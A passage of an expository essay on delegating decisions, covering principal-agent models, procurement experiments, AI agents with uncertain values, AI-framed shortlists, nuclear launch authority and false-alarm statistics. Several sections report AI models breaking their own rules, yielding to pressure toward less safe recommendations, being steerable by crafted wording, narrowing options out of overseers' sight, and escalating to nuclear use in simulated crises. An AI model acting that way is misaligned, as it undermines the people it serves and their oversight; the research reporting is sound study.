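| Hand over with a ceiling of 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

The square root of each loss is the typical error in thousands of tonnes, which is easier to picture. With the less biased officer, the typical error is 289 tonnes if the minister guesses, 176 if she asks, 100 if she hands over the decision and 93 if she also sets a ceiling. The ceiling matters much more with the more biased officer, reducing the typical error from 300 tonnes to 232.

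Full handover is better than guessing as long as b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. With a ceiling, handover is better until b reaches 0.5, where the ceiling has fallen to 0.5, the amount the minister would have chosen without the officer. Asking him is never better than handing over if his advice contains any information. When his report has two intervals, her loss from asking is always exactly 1/48 larger, and finer reports narrow the gap without reversing it.

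Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask the agent for information and decide herself, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. If the minister already knew that the district needed between 400 and 600 tonnes, for example, guessing 500 would leave a typical error of only 58 tonnes. Handing the decision to an officer who wants 100 tonnes too much would increase the error, and even the best ceiling on the officer's choice would gain her nothing.

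The minister must also be willing to leave the officer's choices alone. If he sends 500 tonnes, she can work out that the district needed 400, and she'll be tempted to take 100 back. Once he expects that, he'll start to exaggerate, and his decisions will again be only advice to her. Sah and Stiglitz's point about intervention applies here too, because the right to step in can reduce what she gains from delegating.

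### Intermediaries, vetoes and shorter lists

Dessein also finds that the principal should sometimes give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the officer wants 300 tonnes too much, and a regional official wants 150 too much. The officer can't credibly tell the minister anything, but he can credibly tell the regional official something because their preferences are only 150 tonnes apart. If the regional official decides after hearing from him, the minister's average loss is about 0.066. This is less than her loss if she guesses or gives the officer full authority, but more than her loss if she lets the officer decide up to a ceiling.

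Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who fears a veto proposes what he expects to be approved, so his proposals reflect less of what he knows. Sah and Stiglitz's case for a second approval still holds, because their reviewers make honest mistakes, whereas Dessein's agent knows more than the principal and slants his choice in a known direction.

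Anesi and Seidmann found that when only a few situations are possible, the principal may need to rule out options in the middle as well as setting a ceiling, so that the agent can't compromise. Their example is a jury that might convict on a lesser charge because its members are unsure about murder, even though nobody thinks the lesser crime took place.

Suppose a district needs either nothing or 1,000 tonnes, and the officer always wants to send 300 tonnes more than it needs. If he may send any amount, he sends 300 tonnes to a district that needs none. If he may send only 0 or 1,000, he sends that district nothing, because 300 is closer to 0 than to 1,000. When the district does need 1,000 tonnes, he sends 1,000. The minister gets the right decision in both cases, despite the officer's large bias, without having to find out what the district needs.

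Anesi and Seidmann also found that, at intermediate levels of bias, a principal may prefer an agent who knows less. In the example of the district that may need any amount up to 1,000 tonnes, the officer who wants to send 300 too much might be able to find out only whether it needs more or less than 500. The minister lets him send either 300 or 810 tonnes. If the need is below 500, it averages 250, so he would like to send 550 and picks 300 as the closer option. If the need is above 500, he picks 810. Her average loss is about 0.024, less than half of the 0.054 she could achieve with a fully informed officer and the best ceiling. A fully informed officer given the same two options would send 810 whenever the need was above 255 tonnes.

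This is a reason to check what an agent can do with each piece of information before providing it. Priyanshu and colleagues tested hiding users' finances from AI agents, and their results also suggest doing this.

### Removing prior approval in Punjab

Governments often keep a veto over small purchases to prevent corruption. In Punjab, Pakistan, officers who bought supplies for public offices needed approval from government accountants before they could pay. Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to test what would happen if officers depended less on that approval (*The allocation of authority in organizations*, 2021).

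The researchers randomly assigned 600 procurement officers in 26 districts to four groups. One group received more autonomy, through cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list that limited the documents an accountant could demand from them. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value for money. A third got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9%, without lowering the quality of what they bought. Bonuses had little effect on average.

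Both results depended on the accountant. Autonomy lowered prices more when the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, probably because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. Bonuses worked only under accountants who did not delay. However hard an officer bargains, he can't offer a supplier prompt payment if the accountant controls the date.

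The accountants were supposed to protect the public from dishonest officers, but they were agents too, with goals of their own. Taking authority away from an officer gives it to whoever checks him, so an assessor has to compare the officer with the checker. In the model's terms, the government did better in districts with slow accountants by accepting whatever bias the officers had in order to avoid the accountants' bias.

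The experiment tested autonomy for officers who already had the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, warns that permanent autonomy might attract dishonest people to these posts. It might also attract better accountants, since their posts would carry less power over purchases and so appeal to different applicants. The summary recommends rigorous audits after the purchase instead of prior approval. Olken's results from Indonesian village roads support combining autonomy with later audits. But both studies concern goods or works that an auditor can price or measure afterwards, so they are weaker evidence about decisions whose results take years to appear.

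### When the bias is unknown

So far the minister has known the officer's bias exactly. She is unlikely to know it for a new officer, and even less likely to know it for an AI agent. Suppose the officer's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If she hands over completely, her average loss is the average of b², which is 0.05. With an officer whose bias was certain to be 0.2, she would lose only 0.04. The uncertainty increases her loss because squaring gives extra weight to the larger bias. Squaring also means that an agent equally likely to send 300 tonnes too little or 300 too much causes the same average loss as one that always sends 300 too much, even though the first agent's errors average zero.

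A ceiling still works well. The best one is now 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 776 tonnes, and her average loss falls to 0.033. If she could learn each officer's bias and set his ceiling accordingly, her average loss would fall only slightly further, to 0.031. In this example, setting a ceiling reduces her loss far more than learning the officer's exact bias does. If she didn't know whether he wanted too much or too little, she would need a floor as well.

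*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to AI systems whose beliefs and values are both uncertain. In its framework, whether to delegate depends on the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it.

One of their examples shows accuracy and values pulling in opposite directions. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 2, so she opens it. Bob can first rule out one of the values that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which. Working through the 12 equally likely cases gives her an average of 1.92, so she should decide for herself.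 (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict by a wider margin, because their sum omits two of the gains listed in their own table.)

Another example in the paper does not support its conclusion. The box contains a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it closed. Bob has the same kind of extra information but values gains and losses differently, and he charges a $50 fee that the paper says Alice should pay. Over the 12 cases, his decisions earn her only about $23 on average, less than half his fee. The paper's scoring obscures this by crediting Bob with avoiding a $450 loss, fee included, when he leaves the worst box closed. The theorems don't depend on this example, but it shows why it is important to compare what an agent adds with what the agent costs.

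Reach can justify delegation even if the agent is no more accurate. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes, each equally likely to come up, and opens only those with a non-negative average value. The boxes are then worth 2, 0 and 0 to her. Bob reasons exactly as she does, but he also has access to two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 to her. Her average is 0.67 when she decides and 1.9 when he does. An AI agent that can deal with suppliers on every continent might be worth using in the ministry for the same reason, though it could also lose money in ways that no official would have come across.

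### Delegating everything and delegating one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a principal should let an agent who shares her values make any decision whatever. The answer comes from a theorem that Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. She should do so exactly when she totally trusts the agent, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects the quantity to be at least t too. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

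E(X | the agent's expectation of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the principal's own expectation.

The two-state example in the paper meets this condition. The principal thinks that states a and b are equally likely. If a is true, the agent gives it a probability of 80%, and if b is true, the agent gives it 90%. The principal has to bet on one of the states, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Her own guess is worth 0 on average. The agent always bets on the true state, so delegating is worth 1. The agent can still be too cautious. It refuses a bet that wins 1 in state a and loses 5 in state b, even when a is true. But the principal would have refused as well, so delegating leaves her no worse off.

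An overconfident agent fails the test. Suppose that when an AI system gives a road at least a 90% chance of being open, the road is open only 70% of the time. Sending a convoy gains 1 if the road is open and loses 4 if it is closed. The system calculates an expected gain of at least 0.5 and sends the convoy, but the true average is a loss of 0.5. The minister would have done better to keep the convoy at home, even though the system might be right about roads more often than she is.

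If the agent's values may also differ from the principal's, delegating every decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, the principal should do it only if learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values would bring her to agree with its preferences. Whenever she would then prefer one plan to another, the agent must prefer it too. If they would still disagree about any pair of plans, the choice between those two is among the decisions she has handed over, and the agent will make it wrongly.

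Even a small difference in values produces such pairs. Suppose the minister cares equally about grain for towns and grain for villages, while an AI agent values a tonne for the villages at 0.9 of a tonne for the towns. If the choice is between 950 tonnes for the towns and 1,000 for the villages, the agent picks the towns, but the minister would pick the villages. If it is between 500 and 1,000, they agree. They disagree only when the towns would get between 90% and 100% of what the villages would get.

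She could therefore safely let this agent handle a kind of decision where the options nearly always differ by more than that. She couldn't safely let it make every decision, particularly if it can also influence which options come up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about rewards that leave something out is a reason to take even small differences in goals seriously when an agent can optimize very strongly for its own goal.

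The paper's rain bet shows how limiting an agent's decisions relaxes the requirement on its beliefs. The principal gives rain a 50% chance. She knows that the agent is badly underconfident and will say 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it is not. Someone will offer the agent a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and the agent will buy it if x is below its own probability of rain.

If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys only when it is going to rain, which is the right choice. It never buys above 0.6 and always buys below 0.4. The principal, who puts the chance of rain at 50%, would have done the same in both cases. She can therefore delegate the bet at any price, even though she would disagree with the agent about many tickets. For example, at a price of 0.9, she would want to buy once she knew the agent had said 60%, but the agent refuses.

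Delegating is safe here, but she can do better by asking the agent for its probability, working out whether it will rain, and deciding herself. The agent shares her values, so it has no reason to mislead her. At a price of 0.9, asking earns her 0.05 on average, compared with nothing if the agent decides. Asking was worse than delegating in the model of the biased officer. It is better here because the agent's weakness is in how it uses its information, which she knows how to correct for.

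In practice the minister won't know which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest adding up what each party would lose by accepting bad gambles and refusing good ones, weighted by how likely each gamble is. If the agent would face the same gambles as the minister, she should delegate when its total is lower than hers. If the agent's reach means it would face different gambles, she has to compare the gains as well. The totals depend on which decisions she expects, so an agent she should delegate to in ordinary seasons may be the wrong choice in famine years.

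They also suggest sometimes delegating, sometimes not, and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard method for doing this settled on the better choice. They accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a minister can't let several harvests fail in order to learn from them.

### Agents that are not ideally rational

The theorem on differing values assumes that the agent has consistent beliefs and values and always chooses what it expects to be best. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds, particularly for AI systems. They argue that their result still sets a minimum on how hard it is to delegate everything, since an agent that doesn't meet these assumptions could only make it harder.

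That argument looks sound for delegating everything. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. A minister with consistent preferences who isn't indifferent between any two of the plans must disagree with at least one of those choices. An inconsistent agent therefore can't pass a test that covers every decision.

The harm from an agent's inconsistency can depend on whether its lapses are random or can be triggered by others. In the two-state example, suppose the agent acts against its own beliefs in a random share e of cases. Delegating is then worth 1 − 2e, which is still better than the principal's guess as long as e is less than one half. But if a supplier can trigger the lapses by wording an offer in a certain way, the agent may make the wrong choice every time that supplier is involved.

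The evidence on real agents is mixed. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, the larger models' preferences were more consistent and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a model may not act on the preferences it states. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule in He and colleagues' startup simulation, predicting its decision from its stated beliefs and values would have given the wrong answer.

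An assessor should therefore base the calculation on what the agent does in repeated trials of the relevant decision. She can reword the same case, reverse the order of the options and add irrelevant details. If the choices stay the same, it makes sense to reason about the agent's goals. If they change, she can still estimate how often it makes good decisions, but she shouldn't assume that the figure will hold when someone else writes the questions.

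### When the AI frames the options

Many organisations try to avoid these problems by having an AI system make recommendations and a person approve them. The person keeps formal authority, but real authority may pass to the system, because it has read the files and the person hasn't.

Suppose the ministry has 200 possible suppliers, and an AI system gives the minister a shortlist of three to choose from, with a summary of each. If the system is biased towards large foreign firms, all three may be large foreign firms, and she won't know about the local co-operative that would have been cheaper. Here the agent limits the principal's options, whereas the minister, as principal, limited the district officer's options when she set a ceiling.

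Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that the company that developed the AI system also influences decisions, because its training determined which recommendations the system tends to make. An organisation that uses the system can change the instructions and documents it gives the system, but it can't redo the training. Park calls the range of recommendations the organisation can still get by making such changes the system's behavioural feasible set.

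To measure it, Park wrote 20 business decisions, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it, or stop and find the source. In each case, one option fitted the values that developers usually train for, such as safety and honesty, while the other favoured profit or efficiency. Park put every case to four models 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, competitors and a financial crisis. The table shows how often pressure changed the majority recommendation in cases where it had at first been the safer or more honest option.

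| Model | Cases favouring that option at first | Recommendations reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park also derives a measure of how far a system's behaviour has to shift before its recommendation reverses. If the system makes its usual recommendation with probability p, the measure is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). This is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so the last few percentage points of consistency greatly increase the shift required. In the trained Llama model, pressure reversed two of the four recommendations that were easiest to shift by this measure, and none of the nine hardest.

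It isn't clear that a system should give way to this kind of pressure. A minister who worries about flattery would want an adviser that doesn't change its mind when she sounds impatient, and shareholders' unhappiness has no bearing on whether contaminated food is safe. The untrained Llama model's flexibility isn't impressive either, because the model was close to indifferent to begin with. It chose the safer option 58% of the time on average in the cases where it favoured that option, so a small shift counted as a reversal. Park concludes that better instructions can't solve the problem, but the experiment used deliberately simple instructions and only four models, all small. The results show that these systems lean in particular directions, but not how far a determined user could move them.

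The differences between developers are harder to dismiss. In cases that affected third parties, pressure reversed 78% of GPT-5 mini's recommendations and 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Park also asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups with competing claims on a company. Before instruction training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training changed which groups the model favoured, but the rankings stayed about as far from equal treatment as before. A ministry that changes supplier or installs an update may therefore change whose interests its advice favours without anyone deciding to.

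Park suggests that organisations may come to like this arrangement. If officials can't agree whether to put safety or speed first, an AI system that always recommends safety spares them the argument. They would hand over the most contentious decisions first and gradually lose the ability to settle them themselves. Nobody has tested this prediction, but an assessor can check which decisions a ministry refers to its AI system and whether officials used to argue about them.

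Human reviewers don't reliably notice bad recommendations, which limits their value as a safeguard. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. These were trained specialists examining the evidence themselves, which many people who sign off on AI recommendations don't do.

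A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI systems usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were more accurate than the system and to hurt when the system was more accurate, apparently because people are poor at judging when to overrule the system. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems were much weaker than those of 2026. Better systems make fewer mistakes, but they also leave more reviewers checking work by a system more accurate than they are.

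Requiring an official to approve an AI system's recommendations can do harm. Suppose the system recommends the wrong supplier in 10 cases out of 100. The official corrects a quarter of those mistakes but also overrules 5% of the good recommendations, choosing a worse supplier each time. The ministry ends up with 12 wrong choices instead of 10, because he missed 7.5 and added 4.5. He would help only if he caught more than 45% of the system's mistakes or overruled fewer of its good recommendations.

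The ministry can measure how much the AI system's recommendations influence its officials' decisions. It could give two randomly chosen groups of officials the same past procurement files, with the system recommending supplier A to one group and supplier B to the other. If 85% of the first group choose A and only 25% of the second do, the recommendation has changed the outcome in about 60% of cases. If the recommendation makes little difference to their choices, the officials are deciding for themselves. The ministry should also test the shortlist by adding, for one group, a good supplier that the system left out, since officials who resist a bad recommendation may still consider only the suppliers on the list.

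If officials mostly follow the system's recommendations, the ministry could have them record their own choice before they see the recommendation, at least for a random sample of cases. It could also have someone else draw up the shortlist. Both measures take time, and both work only if officials can get information that did not come through the system. If they can't, the ministry should judge the arrangement as if it had handed the decision to the AI agent, and limit what the agent may buy accordingly.

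## Arranging decisions that must be made in minutes

The relief ministry can wait a week to find out what its AI agent has bought, but the US president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles in return if warning systems report an incoming nuclear attack. Speed is the main argument for leaving this decision to one person. But a mistake could start a nuclear war that nobody could undo, so a second opinion could also be very valuable.

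### How a US president orders a launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council adopted this policy in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes it as partly a safeguard, because it denies rogue commanders the right to launch weapons on their own.

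The Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for members of Congress, describes the steps roughly as follows:

1. Warning systems detect a possible attack, and the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other military leaders.
2. They tell him what they think is happening and explain his options. If time allows, he may also consult allies.
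3. He picks a prepared plan from a briefcase that a military aide always carries near him, or asks Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another.
4. He proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries.
5. Strategic Command sends the order to the crews, who launch the weapons.

Brookings (2020) adds that the defense secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president, and that the launch crews do their own checks. These checks confirm only that the order is authentic. Nobody has to agree with it, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Officers have to obey only legal orders, so they could object that an attack would kill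 too many civilians. The Congressional Research Service thinks such an objection would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. The estimate that the president has less than ten minutes to decide assumes the longer flight and leaves the rest of the time for the other steps. If those steps take 20 minutes, an order to launch American missiles would come too late to save them from a nearby submarine's attack, even if the president decided instantly.

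Relying on one president to order a nuclear launch also means relying on the card that holds his codes. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in them, and the FBI found it in a bin.

### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these two aims the always/never dilemma. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him, which made retaliation more certain but unauthorised use easier. From the 1960s, the United States fitted many weapons with coded locks, which made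 unauthorised use harder but could also keep a loyal officer from retaliating after losing contact with headquarters.

Below the president, American forces follow a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the means of launching one, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the order and then turn their keys or switches together. The controls are too far apart for one person to operate.

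Suppose each officer would carry out a genuine order 98% of the time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without one (these figures are invented). If both officers must act, and they behave independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 1 in 100 million, but the chance that a genuine order is carried out also falls, to 96%.

The Air Force makes up for this by having several crews. Five launch centres control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and a launch normally needs commands from only two of them, so three crews could refuse without stopping it. If each crew obeys a genuine order 96% of the time, at least two of the five will do so more than 99.99% of the time.

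These arrangements don't protect against a mistake by the president. If he responds to a false alarm, his order will still carry the right codes, so every crew that checks it will find it genuine.

### Launch authority in other countries

Other nuclear states divide the authority differently, although they keep many details secret. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, the Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have access to the nuclear codes. It is unclear whether all three must take part, but the system's designers meant to prevent a launch by one person. In France, the president alone can order a launch, though two senior military officers may be involved.

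In India, a political council led by the prime minister has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and in Pakistan a committee of ministers and military chiefs does. The British prime minister decides alone. The prime minister also writes sealed letters in advance, without time pressure, with instructions for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government.

Russia's leaders would have about as little warning as America's. If Russia does require more than one person to authorize a launch, short flight times alone don't make sole authority necessary.

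### How much to believe an alarm

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how accurate the warning system is. Suppose one in a thousand of the situations a system evaluates is a real attack, and the system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1% of other situations. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the probability that any one alarm is real is about 9%.

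Now suppose that a second system, with the same accuracy but entirely independent, also gives an alarm. Both systems detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but both give a false alarm in only about ten of the harmless situations. The chance of attack is now 98 out of 108, or 91%. In general, after n independent alarms it is

pdⁿ/(pdⁿ + (1 − p)fⁿ),

where p is the share of situations that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

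The result depends heavily on p. If just one situation in a million is an attack, even two independent alarms imply only a 1% chance of attack. If leaders in a crisis believe the chance is already one in ten, a single alarm raises it to 92%. A president who overestimates an enemy's hostility will therefore find false alarms much more convincing.

Like joint approval, waiting for both systems to agree means missing more real attacks, 2% instead of 1%. This matters less if the country can still retaliate after the missiles land.

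### Alarms with a shared cause

The second alarm adds much less if the same fault can set off both systems. In the table, each system still gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, but some of those false alarms come from a fault that affects both.

| Share of each system's false alarms caused by a shared fault | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |
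| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

If the two systems share even a tenth of their false alarms, the attack is slightly more likely to be imaginary than real.

Three false alarms from the Cold War show how such faults arise. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The command posts seemed to confirm one another because they were all showing data from the same source. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles, and ended the alarm within minutes.

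In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false missile counts into the messages that the warning centre sent to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the counts differed from post to post and kept changing. The sensors showed no attack. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Because the five reports had the same cause, they provided about as much evidence as one alarm, which under the assumptions above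 implies a 9% chance of attack. Someone who treated them as independent would have calculated that an attack was virtually certain.

Each time, it helped to have information that had not come through the faulty part of the system. A second official reading the same screen in 1979 would have seen the same attack. Anyone assessing a warning system should therefore trace each source back to its sensor. This is a large task in the United States, since the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

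### Requiring someone else's consent

One proposal would require a second official, such as the defense secretary or the vice-president, to consent to a nuclear launch. This would help most if the president were drunk, ill or enraged, because a second person is unlikely to be in the same state at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists reports a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

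Requiring a second official's agreement would help much less with a false alarm, because that official would probably be in the same emergency conference, hearing the same wrong assessment. A president can also appoint a defense secretary who agrees with him and dismiss one who doesn't. The vice-president is harder to dismiss but may have had little preparation.

The official might also be dead or out of reach when a real attack came. Naming several officials, any one of whom could consent, would reduce this risk but make it easier for a president to get consent for a bad order. If each of three officials would independently refuse a bad order 80% of the time, a president who could ask all of them would still find one willing to agree 49% of the time. It would be safer to put them in a fixed order and let the president ask the next one only if he can't reach the one before.

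Another proposal would require approval from Congress before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a 2017 bill that would have required Congress to declare war before any first use, but would have left the president sole authority to retaliate. Members of Congress introduced several bills on first use in 2025. Another bill would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress has not declared war.

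The case for involving Congress is strong when no missiles are on their way. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2017 that an immediate decision is rarely needed, and that in most scenarios there would be time to involve several people. Unlike the cabinet, members of Congress also don't depend on the president for their jobs. Opponents reply that a debate would warn the enemy, who might then attack first. They also worry that allies would feel less protected, since the United States has deliberately never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* notes that whether Congress may limit the president's power in this way is an unresolved legal question.

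This rule would not prevent a launch caused by a false alarm. The president would be using nuclear weapons first, but he and everyone carrying out his order would believe they were retaliating. Congressional approval protects against an unwise decision to start a nuclear war, and Dumbacher says current reform proposals aim to prevent such a decision. Dumbacher also considers a launch by miscalculation arguably more likely today than a massive attack by another nuclear power. If that is right, the time available for checking a warning deserves at least as much attention as who gives consent.

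### Forces that can wait

If enough weapons will survive an attack, a president doesn't have to decide in ten minutes and can wait until missiles have landed or the alarm has proved false. Submarines can survive because they are hard to find at sea, and bombers can survive by leaving their bases during a crisis.

Let q be the chance that an attack is real, V the advantage of launching at once instead of after the attack, and C the harm done by launching in response to a false alarm. Launching at once is better only if

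qV > (1 − q)C.

After a single alarm with a 9% chance of attack, V would have to be about ten times as large as C for launching to be better than waiting. After two independent alarms, waiting is still better if C is more than about ten times V. C easily exceeds that threshold when V consists mainly of saving some land-based missiles, because C is the harm of a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. Adding submarines reduces V further, because the country loses less by waiting.

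V would be much larger if waiting could make retaliation impossible. The Congressional Research Service notes that an attack might damage the command system as well as the weapons. Surviving submarines are of little use if nobody with authority is alive to send an order, or if the order can't reach them. A government that wants to be able to wait also needs protected communications and a clear line of succession.

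Some analysts would go further and remove the option of launching before the enemy's missiles land. Others object that the president can already choose to wait, that his advisers are unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. The second objection, which concerns the value of p in the alarm calculation, is reasonable in quiet times, but the same advisers might judge an identical signal very differently during a war.

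### Current policy on AI in nuclear command

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a White House briefing that the two countries had never made this statement before. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. By August 2026, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had promised human control in some form.

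These promises concern the decision itself, but AI can influence a president long before that. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said that nuclear operations were not a priority for the Defense Department's use of AI, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects and ideas for early warning. Northrop Grumman, a weapons manufacturer, has worked on software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles or detect faulty sensors. The Pentagon also plans to combine information from satellites, radar and other intelligence.

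Suppose that AI reduced the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, while lowering detection from 99% to 98%. One alarm would then mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. But if the AI merged the satellite and radar data and gave the president a single verdict with those error rates, he would be worse off than with two independent alarms from the old systems, which mean a 91% chance. He also couldn't see when the satellites and radars disagreed. Designers could avoid this by continuing to show officers each sensor's data separately.

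Nobody can measure how well such a system would detect a large nuclear attack, because no such attack has ever happened. False alarms are easier to count, but showing with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one situation in 10,000 would take about 30,000 representative situations without a false alarm.

Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people. The American military was using AI to identify targets during the war, but that alone doesn't establish that AI caused this mistake.

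AI may also affect decisions made before anyone launches a missile. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes military interest in using AI to predict launches and disable enemy weapons in advance. Even if a person approved every such attack, satisfying the promise of human control, an enemy that feared losing its missiles would have a reason to use them sooner.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. For example, states could promise that at least one warning channel will work without AI, or that a person will examine the sensor data before anyone briefs the leader. Otherwise, a president with ten minutes and one AI assessment might keep formal authority over the launch while the AI largely determined the decision.

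### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

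At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulator's random accidents made its choices more extreme. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it, but in the main text that it did not.) Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

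Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. Nine of the games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in these, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A developer who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much more cautious than it was. However, the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

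The rules also rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted fully only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant certain destruction. A model that took those instructions seriously had good reason to attack. Deaths did not affect the score, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would weigh millions of lives.

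Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got very different results with single multiple-choice questions. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, fewer than 2% of each model's answers were to use nuclear weapons, while 8% to 22% were to make nuclear threats. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so at least for that model, the difference can't come from comparing different systems. The rules and the repeated contest probably matter a great deal.

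The answers were also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite answer. Asking the same model five times would reveal some of this instability, but five matching answers could still come from one error, as the five false missile warnings did in 1983.

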